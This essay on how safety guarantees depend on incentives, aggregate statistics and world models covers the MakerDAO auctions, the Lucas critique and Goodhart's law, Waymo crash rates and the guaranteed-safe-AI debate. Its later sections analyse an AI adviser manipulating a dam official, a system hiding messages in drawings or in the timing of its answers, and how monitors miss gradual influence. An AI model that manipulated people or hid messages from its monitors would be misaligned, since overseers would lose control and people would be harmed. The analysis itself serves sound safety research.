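Li's definition may explain only part of the improvement. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) considers an auction that displays a clock but keeps sealed-bid rules, and so is not obviously strategy-proof. The display alone removes about half of the difference in bidding errors. The paper argues that this happens because a clock leads people to compare each bid with the next one. A clock can also help AI bidders. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), GPT-4o's bidding error fell from 10.7 to 0.8 per cent.

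Rules that are obviously strategy-proof also require less trust in the institution that runs them. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer could look at the winner's bid and invent a second-highest bid just below it, so a suspicious bidder has reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In a clock auction, a bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches the item's value to them, even if the auctioneer invents rivals. Li proves a general version of this result, in which the organiser keeps only the promises that each participant can check.

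Institutions that need a stable match cannot replace deferred acceptance with an obviously strategy-proof procedure, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out. A match is stable when no student and programme both prefer each other to the partners they got.

### The MakerDAO auctions

MakerDAO is a lending system that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In early 2020, borrowers typically locked up ether, Ethereum's own currency, and received Dai, a currency meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether lost too much value to secure the loan, the program auctioned it for Dai. The auctions relied on the incentive to outbid others for profit when ether was about to sell far below its market price.

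On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the fall triggered 4,447 auctions, and only about four bidders were active. Two bid close to zero. A third, run by MakerDAO's foundation, could not bid for several hours because of technical problems on the congested network. The fourth ran out of Dai.

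The program sold the ether to the highest bidder, as its rules required. Cryptonewz (2020) reports that 1,462 of 3,994 lots, or 36.6 per cent, sold for practically nothing, with losses of $8.325 million. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether anyone had planned this as an attack.

Rivals had a very strong incentive to outbid the zero bidders. ForkLog reports that bidders paid a fraction of a Dai for as much as 50 ether, which was worth about $5,000. But these rivals lacked the means to bid. An argument from incentives must therefore also assume that participants are able to act on their incentives.

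Having several bidders gave less protection than it seemed to, because they failed together. The crash that caused the auctions also congested the network and used up the bidders' Dai.

The auctions left the system about 5.4 million Dai short. Under its rules, the program covered the gap by creating and selling new voting tokens, which diluted the value of existing ones. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 new tokens for 5.3 million Dai. Token holders also voted to change the auction settings. Cryptonewz reports that an earlier change had cut the minimum time for bids from three days to ten minutes. According to DELab's *Coronavirus and blockchains*, the repair lengthened the auctions to give other bidders time to respond and allowed USDC, a currency tied to the dollar, as collateral. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports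 that the borrowers got no compensation. Kjaeer (2021) judged in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* that MakerDAO had fixed most of the faults, and noted that it had recently rebuilt the auctions.

These votes also limit how long a model based on written rules stays valid. A verifier could have modelled the program exactly on 11 March, but the model would have been out of date within weeks.

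### When incentives predict better than records

When an institution's rules change, records of behaviour under the old rules may no longer apply, but designers can recalculate the incentives. Incentive arguments therefore have an advantage in predicting new institutions, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

The evidence is strongest for simple choices, since people who picked prizes in turn made mistakes far less often than people who ranked them in advance. Designers also have to know each participant's payoffs, which is easy when the prizes are cash and harder when the participants are doctors who care about where their families live. Someone who wants the institution to fail has different payoffs from other participants.

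Side deals can change the payoffs too. Li's theory assumes that participants cannot pay or punish one another after the procedure ends. In Rees-Jones's survey, 3 per cent of students said that a residency programme had offered to rank them higher if they ranked it highly. The match's rules forbid such offers.

High stakes help if they make people look for good advice. Medical students who had received advice from the match's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank the imaginary programmes correctly, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Li's larger prizes and the Israeli scholarships showed that high stakes alone are not enough.

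With few participants, designers can examine each one's payoffs and means, and a proof that assumes everyone is honest is more likely to apply. If each person independently has a 23 per cent chance of misreporting, two people will both be honest 59 per cent of the time, but ten will all be honest only 7 per cent of the time. But small groups can also collude more easily. For example, four bidders in a market can quickly agree not to compete.

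In a large match with confusing rules, it is better to assume a measured rate of misreporting than to assume that everyone is honest. Designers can then try to prove that the outcome stays acceptable no matter which participants make up the share that misreports.

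## Aggregate regularities as a basis for guarantees

Designers who rely on a measured rate of misreporting need that rate to stay about the same from year to year, as many rates do. An *aggregate regularity* is a stable statistical pattern in a population whose individual members are unpredictable. For example, an insurer can predict quite accurately how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

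### Why totals are steadier than people

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet found such a pattern in the records of the French criminal courts. In *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* (English edition, 1842), he reported that about 7,000 to 8,000 people were accused in these courts in each of twelve years. The number accused at each age was even steadier than the number of deaths at each age in Paris. He wrote that we can predict how many people will become forgers or poisoners almost as we can predict births and deaths, in a passage reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*.

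Totals are steady because individual surprises mostly cancel out. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fire in a given year, expects 10 fires a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3.1, or 31 per cent of the expected total. With a million customers, it expects 10,000 fires, with a standard deviation of about 100, or 1 per cent. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of customers, but if the fires are independent, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

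A regularity of this kind needs four conditions:

- **Many members.** With ten customers, one fire is a large surprise.
- **Weak dependence.** One person's outcome must reveal little about another's. Home insurance in the United States usually excludes floods, because one flood can damage thousands of houses.
- **Stable causes.** Quetelet expected the same totals only "under the influence of the same causes", and thought that better laws and education would reduce crime.
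- **Nobody steering the total.** People who want to overwhelm a call centre can agree to ring at the same moment.

The French totals varied more than they would have if people had chosen independently. A total of about 7,500 independent events has a standard deviation of about 87, so the highest and lowest of twelve yearly totals would typically differ by about 280. Quetelet's differed by about 1,000. Some shared cause, perhaps bad harvests or the zeal of prosecutors, probably affected many cases at once.

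### How a small correlation undoes the averaging

Suppose each of N people has probability p of committing a harmful act in a year, and T is the total number of acts. Each person contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of T, which is the square of its standard deviation. If any two people's acts have correlation ρ, each ordered pair adds another ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=Np(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

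If each of a million people takes an action with probability p = 0.001, the average total is 1,000. If they act independently, the standard deviation is √999, or about 32. If the correlation between any two people is ρ = 0.001, the variance is about 1,001 times larger, and the standard deviation rises to about 1,000.

| Number of people | Average total | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.001 |
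|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 316 | 100,000 |

The correlation hardly matters in a small group, but in a large one it accounts for nearly all the variation, and adding more people no longer helps. A correlation of 0.001 also matters more than it sounds. If we learn that one person has committed the act, the chance that any other given person will do so rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p), which doubles it here.

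One AI system that advises everybody could easily create a correlation of this size. Suppose a million people used to ask their own pharmacists how to combine their medicines, and the pharmacists made mostly unrelated mistakes. Now they all ask the same system. In 99 years out of 100, 0.09 per cent of them harm themselves by following its advice. In the remaining year, a faulty update raises this to 1.1 per cent. The average risk is still about 0.1 per cent, and the correlation is about 0.001. But about 900 people harm themselves in an ordinary year, and 11,000 do in the bad one.

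Past totals would probably not reveal the problem. Ten years of records have a 90 per cent chance of containing no faulty update, in which case the total would be steady at around 900.

Designers who know only the average and the standard deviation can still state a limit. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that a total is at least k standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 1 per cent when k is 9.95. This gives a limit of about 1,300 harmful acts if people act independently and about 11,000 if ρ = 0.001. The example of the faulty update shows that the second limit can't be much lower.

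If ten unrelated systems each advised a tenth of the people, the standard deviation would fall from about 1,000 to about 320. The systems would have to fail independently, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on much the same data.

### Mortgage defaults in 2007–08

The financial crisis of 2007–08 was partly a failure to allow for correlation between mortgage defaults. Banks combined thousands of American mortgages into pools and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. The safest claims lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, so their value depended on the overall default rate rather than on any particular borrower.

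Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the safest claim on the pool loses money only if more than 150 default. If defaults are independent, the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, and a loss is practically impossible. Suppose instead that 4 per cent of borrowers default in normal conditions and 24 per cent in a housing slump, which has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Each mortgage still has a 5 per cent chance of default, but the safest claim now loses money about one time in 20.

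American house prices then fell across most of the country at once. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had given top-rated securities of one complex kind a 0.12 per cent chance of failing within five years. About 28 per cent of them failed, more than 200 times as many as predicted. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's, another agency, later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

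The old default records understated the risk of each loan as well as leading to the error about correlation. The default rate in those records had helped create a market in which lenders could sell their loans to investors, and these lenders had less reason than those in earlier years to check whether borrowers could repay.

### Why regularities break when somebody uses them

Three well-known warnings concern this problem. People often treat them as one idea, but they identify different causes.

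In the *Lucas critique*, set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that people choose how to act partly by forecasting what a government will do. When the government adopts a new policy, they change how they choose, and the relationships economists estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Lucas accepted that economic models forecast well in the short term, but concluded that simulations with them "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of a different policy.

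One of Lucas's examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a share k of what they regard as their lasting income, which they estimate from present and past earnings. The immediate effect of an extra dollar on spending is then

$$k(1-\beta\lambda).$$

Here β is how much people value next year's income relative to this year's, and λ is the weight they give to past income in forecasting future income. With k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.2, people spend 73 cents of an extra dollar. If a government starts to vary taxes from year to year, so that most changes in income become temporary, people give past income more weight, and λ might rise to 0.9. They then spend 13 cents, though their tastes haven't changed. An economist who used the 73 cents measured under the old policy to predict the effect of the new one would be badly wrong.

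The documented case is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Between 1961 and 1969, US unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent while inflation rose from about 1 to 5.5 per cent, and many economists thought that a government could choose its preferred combination. By 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation 9.1 per cent. Higher oil prices explain part of this, but Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people expected inflation and demanded higher wages.

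In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody tries to use them for control, an idea now known as *Goodhart's law*. He was writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that the amount of money in circulation moved with spending and prices, so they set targets for it. Goodhart concedes, in an account reposted in *goodharts law* (2018), that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened these relationships anyway. However, the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that central banks had targeted, which suggests that the targeting partly caused them.

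*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that share the name. Some can occur without anyone reacting to the use of a measure. Suppose cars that brake hard more often also crash more often, because both happen in heavy traffic. A manufacturer that used hard braking as its safety measure and made its cars brake gently would improve the measure but cause more crashes.

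*Campbell's law*, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more an indicator affects decisions about the people judged by it, the more reason they have to falsify it or to distort the work it is meant to monitor. In Atlanta, teachers and head teachers were under heavy pressure to raise test scores. In 2011 state investigators reported that 178 of them, in 44 schools, had taken part in cheating, including correcting pupils' answers. The cheating made the scores an unreliable record of what the children knew.

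A designer who uses a stable rate only to plan for next year may avoid all three problems, unless the forecast changes behaviour, as in performative prediction. Changing the system's policy can cause the problem Lucas described, even if nobody is trying to control or falsify the rate. Campbell's problem arises when a regulator makes an operator's licence depend on its reported accident rate.

### How well people and models predict social outcomes

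Aggregate regularities matter partly because individuals are hard to predict. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested how well models could predict individual outcomes, using data on more than 4,200 American families interviewed repeatedly since a child's birth. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

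*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that layoffs had affected 21 per cent of the families used to train the models. In a group of 1,000 similar families, that rate implies about 210 layoffs, with a standard deviation of 13 if the layoffs are independent. The data therefore give a useful forecast of the total but almost no information about which families will be affected. In a recession, however, the layoffs would not be independent.

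*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the poor results partly to the long gap between the data and the outcome, during which unrecorded chance events occur. These events can make an individual unpredictable but still cancel out across a population.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53), were much more predictable. Scales that combined several survey answers were slightly more predictable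 than other outcomes, with a median of 0.06 compared with 0.02, presumably because some of the noise in single answers averages out.

Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest AI methods, but Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) did in *LifeSentence*, using different data. They wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as sequences of events, such as finishing an apprenticeship or having a child, and trained a language model on them. It predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent. The model was better at timing, but it still got the event or the age wrong in nearly two cases out of three. It was much more accurate on aggregates, closely reproducing the spread of ages at which people marry, have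 children and die.

Aggregates can also be hard to predict when their causes are changing. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports monthly forecasts by teams of researchers for 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. It compares these forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data.

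| | First tournament (May 2020) | Second tournament (November 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Trends on which teams beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the researchers were also no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four of the trends. The forecasts covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the results may understate how accurate experts are in calmer times, but a safety guarantee also has to hold in years like that one.

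### What a bound on a rate can promise

Suppose designers have good evidence that at most one user in 1,000 will misuse a system each year. If the users and their circumstances stay similar, a company with a million users can expect at most about 1,000 cases a year and can hire enough staff to deal with them. This evidence doesn't guarantee any particular person's safety, because the rate is the same whether every user has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing the system or 1,000 of them are certain to and the rest never will.

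A rate is also more useful for some harms than for others. If 1,000 cases are expected and each costs $100, the expected cost is $100,000, which an insurer can cover. If a single case could cause a catastrophe, an expected total of 1,000 makes at least one such case almost certain. The bound on the rate must then be low enough to keep the expected total far below one, and designers have little data on behaviour that rare.

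A bound also doesn't cover a new intervention unless there is separate evidence that people will respond to it in the same way. Simulated populations don't yet provide that evidence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of AI agents play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared fund. First-round contributions were close to those of people for eight of the eleven models. In human groups, contributions rise when players can pay to punish those who give too little. Among the AI agents, this rule lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison. A designer who trusted the simulation because its first round was realistic could have predicted that the rule would have the opposite of its real effect.

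### Human crash rates as a baseline

Automated driving is well suited to aggregate evidence because millions of people drive, most crashes are unrelated to one another, and records go back decades. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a US road death rate of between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If deaths were independent, the rate would have varied by only about half a per cent from year to year, so shared causes matter here too. An operator can compare its own death rate with that of human drivers without predicting what any individual pedestrian will do.

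Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting every crash that involves its cars, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

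The first row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.03 per million miles, which is less than a sixth of the human rate. The count may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" until it gets the police report. Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

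The human figures are also partly estimates. Many drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the difference for injuries would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The choice of city matters more, because the human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

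Other organisations' figures also favour driverless cars. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. The overall difference was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4 per cent higher. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries.

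An overall rate can conceal large differences between kinds of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies this mix for all US operators of driverless cars, which is possible without knowing how far they drove. But a larger share doesn't mean a higher rate, as Waymo's rear-end crashes show.

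Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. If regulators made permission to operate depend on these rates, companies would have a reason to classify crashes as minor or to drive extra miles on easy roads, an example of Campbell's law. IIHS thinks the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

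The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about a service that starts to use them. A software update raises a similar problem, since the 271 million miles cover many versions of the software. An update could also make crashes more correlated than they are among human drivers, because a fault in it can affect every car that receives it. An operator can limit the damage by first sending each update to one car in 100 and comparing crash rates before updating the rest of the fleet.

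## Whether social domains can be modelled conservatively

A car affects people mainly by where it moves, so its designers can fall back on physical limits when their predictions of behaviour fail. An AI system that gives advice affects the world through what its readers believe and decide, so its designers would need a limit on those reactions. It is much less clear where such a limit could come from.

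### An adviser and an official

Suppose an AI system sends text to the official who controls a dam's floodgates, and the safety specification is that the town below must not flood. Let H(m) be the set of decisions that the agent model allows the official to make after reading message m, and let F be the set of decisions that would flood the town. The system may send m only if the two sets have nothing in common:

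$$H(m)\cap F=\varnothing.$$

This leads to a dilemma:

1. If H(m) contains everything the official might do, it includes opening the gates fully, whatever m is. No message passes the test, and neither does silence.
2. For any message to pass, designers have to leave the dangerous decisions out of H(m). The model is then sound only if no official would make those decisions after reading m.
3. Nobody knows how to justify such a limit for open-ended text.

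The guarantee is therefore either vacuous or depends on an unproved claim about the official. Switching to probabilities doesn't help by itself, because if designers know only that the chance of a flood is between 0 and 1, a sound verifier has to use 1.

This problem did not arise in the pedestrian example because the specification forbade contact only while the car was moving, so the car could always satisfy it by stopping. The adviser has no equivalent action, because the official can still flood the town when the adviser is switched off.

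Designers can't fill the gap by testing every message, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character texts using only the 26 letters and the space. Even a short, plain message doesn't determine how people will react. In the Boston radar data, pilots who received an instruction to climb from their warning system flew the opposite way 24 per cent of the time.

### How strongly people respond to AI text

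The fastest sprinter's speed provides a limit on how fast pedestrians can move. Using the most persuasive human to set a similar limit on how much text can persuade a reader could be unsound, because AI has out-persuaded people in experiments and a more capable system might exceed even the best human persuader.

Persuasion experiments don't supply the worst-case limit that a proof needs either. They estimate the average effect of the messages they tested on the people who received them, whereas the limit is the largest effect that any message the system might send could have on anyone who might read it.

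An average shift can differ greatly from the shifts of individuals. On a 100-point scale, an average shift of 20 points could mean that everybody moved 20 points, or that 20 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest stayed put. An average shift of 1 point could mean that 6 per cent of people moved 50 points one way and 4 per cent moved 50 points the other way.

If nobody moved backwards, an average shift of 1 point means that at most 2 per cent of people moved by 50 points or more. That limit is far too high for a safety case that allows one failure in a million, and it covers only messages like the ones in the experiment. A system that had read the official's emails and was trying to get the gates open would send different messages.

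None of this shows that an AI could talk a trained official into flooding a town. Opening the gates is a much more drastic step than changing an opinion, and the official has procedures to follow and colleagues to consult. These are good reasons to think a disaster is unlikely, but they don't establish how unlikely it is.

### The dispute over human psychology

Critics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI have argued about this problem since 2024. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) approved of formal proof in general but argued that a world model only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather designers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

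Andrew Dickson raised similar objections in more detail. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious AI threats involve people, so a strong guarantee would need a precise model of human bodies and minds, and data about their starting state. Researchers had recently mapped about a millionth of one human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For misinformation, designers could not know whose minds to model, because a reader might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger.

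Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a sound model doesn't have to be exact. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could check that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body. This test would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to Dickson's demand for precision. A proof about a pedestrian needs a limit on their speed, not a model of their brain. But while science can supply a limit for the virus, the reply doesn't identify one for a person reading text.

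Ammann also wrote that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people in ways that averages can't capture. Ammann did not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. However, according to the same post, the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with because they could model and exploit human psychology.

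A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds picked up this point and asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. If such systems were to be used only for tasks that designers can verify, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work they could still do. Hatfield-Dodds called "risible" the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and complained that supporters exclude natural language when discussing the approach's feasibility but appeal to the dangers of current and near-future AI when arguing for its importance.

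Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", answered that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This is a reason to want a proof, but it doesn't make people easier to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models more generally, arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model only makes them explicit. They add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

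Other methods face this difficulty too. A developer who tests a chatbot on 10,000 people also assumes that later users will resemble them. But that developer claims only a failure rate among similar people, while a proof about the dam's official has to cover every reaction that might occur. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, which isn't justified just because other methods also make assumptions.

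They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing for manipulation, because the attacker has the easier task. A manipulative system needs only one message that works on one official, and it may get several attempts, whereas the designers need to know that no permitted message works on any official. The system's knowledge of people may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit.

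Of these replies, only narrowing the scope deals with the challenge about psychology, and it does so by giving up open-ended conversation. Supporters have proposed several ways to keep more of the approach's value.

### Comparing outcomes with doing nothing

A specification can ignore floods that would have happened anyway. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. (RSS does something similar when it permits crashes that other drivers cause.)

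Let u stand for everything the world model leaves open, including how the official would react to each message. Write Y(m, u) = 1 if the town floods after message m and 0 if it doesn't, and use ∅ for silence. The specification is then

$$P\big(Y(m,u)=1\ \text{and}\ Y(\varnothing,u)=0\big)\le\varepsilon$$

for every probability distribution that the world model allows. The official's possible reactions fall into four types:

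| Official | After silence | After message m | Does m cause a flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the gates | No flood | No flood | No |
| Opens them in either case | Flood | Flood | No |
| Opens them only after m | No flood | Flood | Yes |
| Opens them only after silence | Flood | No flood | No, m prevents one |

With the baseline, the system can always meet the specification by staying silent, because an official who would have opened the gates anyway no longer counts against it. But a set of everything people might do also includes the case where an official opens the gates only after the system sends message m. The same is true of every other message, however innocent, so silence is the only way to meet the specification. The designers therefore still need to limit how people in the model can react to messages.

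Experiments help less than one might expect, because nobody can observe the same official both with and without the message. Suppose that 2 per cent of officials open the gates after silence and 2 per cent do so after m. The message may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped one 2 per cent and provoked a different 2 per cent. In general, if the two rates are p₀ and pₘ, the share of cases in which m causes a flood lies between

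$$\max(0,\ p_m-p_0)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p_m,\ 1-p_0).$$

When floods are rare, the upper figure is pₘ, the same as without a baseline. To do better, designers need a further assumption about individuals, for example that m never provokes anyone who would otherwise have left the gates shut.

Despite this difficulty, there are good reasons to define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm and benefit using causal models, and show that any definition based only on what actually happens violates basic intuitions in some cases. For example, suppose 50 of 100 patients would survive a disease untreated. Drug A saves 10 of the others and harms nobody. Drug B saves 30 of the others but kills 20 who would have survived. Sixty patients survive with either drug, so the survival rates don't show that drug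 B is the more harmful one.

Richens and colleagues also prove that standard machine-learning algorithms that cannot reason about counterfactuals are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after some changes in conditions. But a counterfactual definition can reveal drug B's 20 deaths only if the causal model already describes how the drug affects different patients. For the dam, the model would have to describe how messages affect different officials.

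Designers also have to choose the baseline for measuring harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite *A causal analysis of harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, which compares a person's outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead of with inaction. If the official has come to rely on the adviser, the adviser's silence during a storm could lead to a flood. Under a do-nothing baseline that silence is harmless by definition, but a baseline in which a human forecaster was still on duty would count the flood as harm.

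### Tasks that need no model of people

Engineers can sometimes make the dangerous action physically impossible. If the river below the dam can carry 500 cubic metres of water a second, a mechanical stop could limit the gates to 400. H(m) can then contain everything the official is able to do after any message, and the gates still cannot flood the town. The proof needs only facts about gates and water. However, the stop would also prevent anyone from releasing more than 400 cubic metres a second in an extreme storm, even if holding the water back might break the dam.

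Omohundro suggests a similar arrangement for machines that make DNA. A biosafety board would write a list of safe sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. The proof would cover the machine, but it would not rule out the board putting a dangerous sequence on the list.

Some supporters want to apply the idea to social institutions. *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* records a proposal to formalize mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting (in which people can buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price) so that future institutions implement them faithfully. A critic objected that this would prove only that the mechanism was implemented correctly. A verified voting program would count every vote accurately even if an AI system had persuaded voters to make a disastrous choice.

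Designers of an electricity grid may need to model only total demand, although that model fails if many people change their behaviour at once.

Hatfield-Dodds raises two objections to relying on narrow tools: the tools may lose out commercially to general AI, and they don't necessarily stay tools. A user can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and have a program carry it out, so only "a trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent. A proof about the tool alone would then not cover most of the danger, but a mechanical stop on the gates would still work, because it doesn't depend on who or what is operating them. Ammann makes the related point that verified infrastructure could limit the damage from AI systems that have no guarantees of their own.

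### Restricting what the system can output

Designers can also limit the system's choice of what to send. For example, an AI system that designs a bridge could hide a message in irrelevant details of the drawings. Ammann proposes requiring two proofs with each answer, one that it is correct and another that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one *bit*, the amount of information in a single yes or no.

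More generally, if K answers are acceptable, the system has K + 1 options, including declining, and its choice can carry up to

$$\log_2(K+1)\ \text{bits}.$$

Another commenter used over-approximation to answer the challenge about psychology. The model would assume that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than N bits, and people would consult the system no more than N times. As the commenter acknowledged, nobody knows a safe value of N, and it may depend on how quickly the bits arrive. The system could also send information through the timing of its answers. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 delays, each answer can carry 10 extra bits, unless the designers release all answers on a fixed schedule.

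Limiting how much information a system can send doesn't limit the consequences of sending it. If the official has agreed to open the gates when the adviser declines to answer, one bit is enough to flood the town. A true and unique answer can also be dangerous, for example if someone asks where the dam is weakest. The restriction is still valuable because a malicious system can only decline or send what an honest one would have sent. But designers still have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

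Uniqueness is also hard to satisfy in ordinary language. If ten words in a memo each have one acceptable synonym, the memo has 1,024 acceptable versions. The official could ask for the highest safe release, to the nearest cubic metre, but not for a balanced summary of the arguments for opening the gates.

Ammann suggests that designers could relax the condition by limiting the *entropy* of the system's choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. This is a much weaker protection, because a system that sends a harmless memo 999 times out of 1,000 and a manipulative one otherwise has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. Limiting the number of possible messages would be safer, because people could then read every permitted message in advance.

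### Short horizons, monitoring and fallback

A proof covering only the next few minutes needs weaker assumptions than one covering a year. Ammann describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which generalises the car's method of always keeping a verified stop in reserve. Before an advanced controller takes each step, the verifier checks only that a simpler, more cautious controller could still return the system to safety afterwards.

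This could work for the dam if floods develop slowly. Suppose the flow becomes dangerous an hour after somebody opens the gates, a sensor checks the flow every 10 minutes, and a backup controller needs 20 minutes to close the gates. The backup closes them within 30 minutes of their opening, whatever the official was thinking, as long as the official can't disable it.

A backup controller can't restore the official's earlier beliefs. The adviser can send a correction, but that is another message, and designers have no bound on how people will respond to it either. The method therefore protects only against harmful actions that someone can reverse in time, so it doesn't help if the official reveals a secret.

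Gradual influence is also hard to detect. Suppose a monitor compares people who use an adviser with people who don't, and looks for a rise from 50 to 51 per cent in the share who support a policy. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, the monitor needs about 39,000 people in each group. It could not distinguish a shift that small in a single official from an ordinary change of mind.

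Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This limits how long a faulty world model stays in use. But the official will remember the adviser's messages from last month, so each new proof has to cover someone it may already have influenced.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee. If a proof depends on a world model, there is still good reason to check the model, as long as the check can detect a failure before the harm occurs.

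### ARIA's programme and similar projects in 2026

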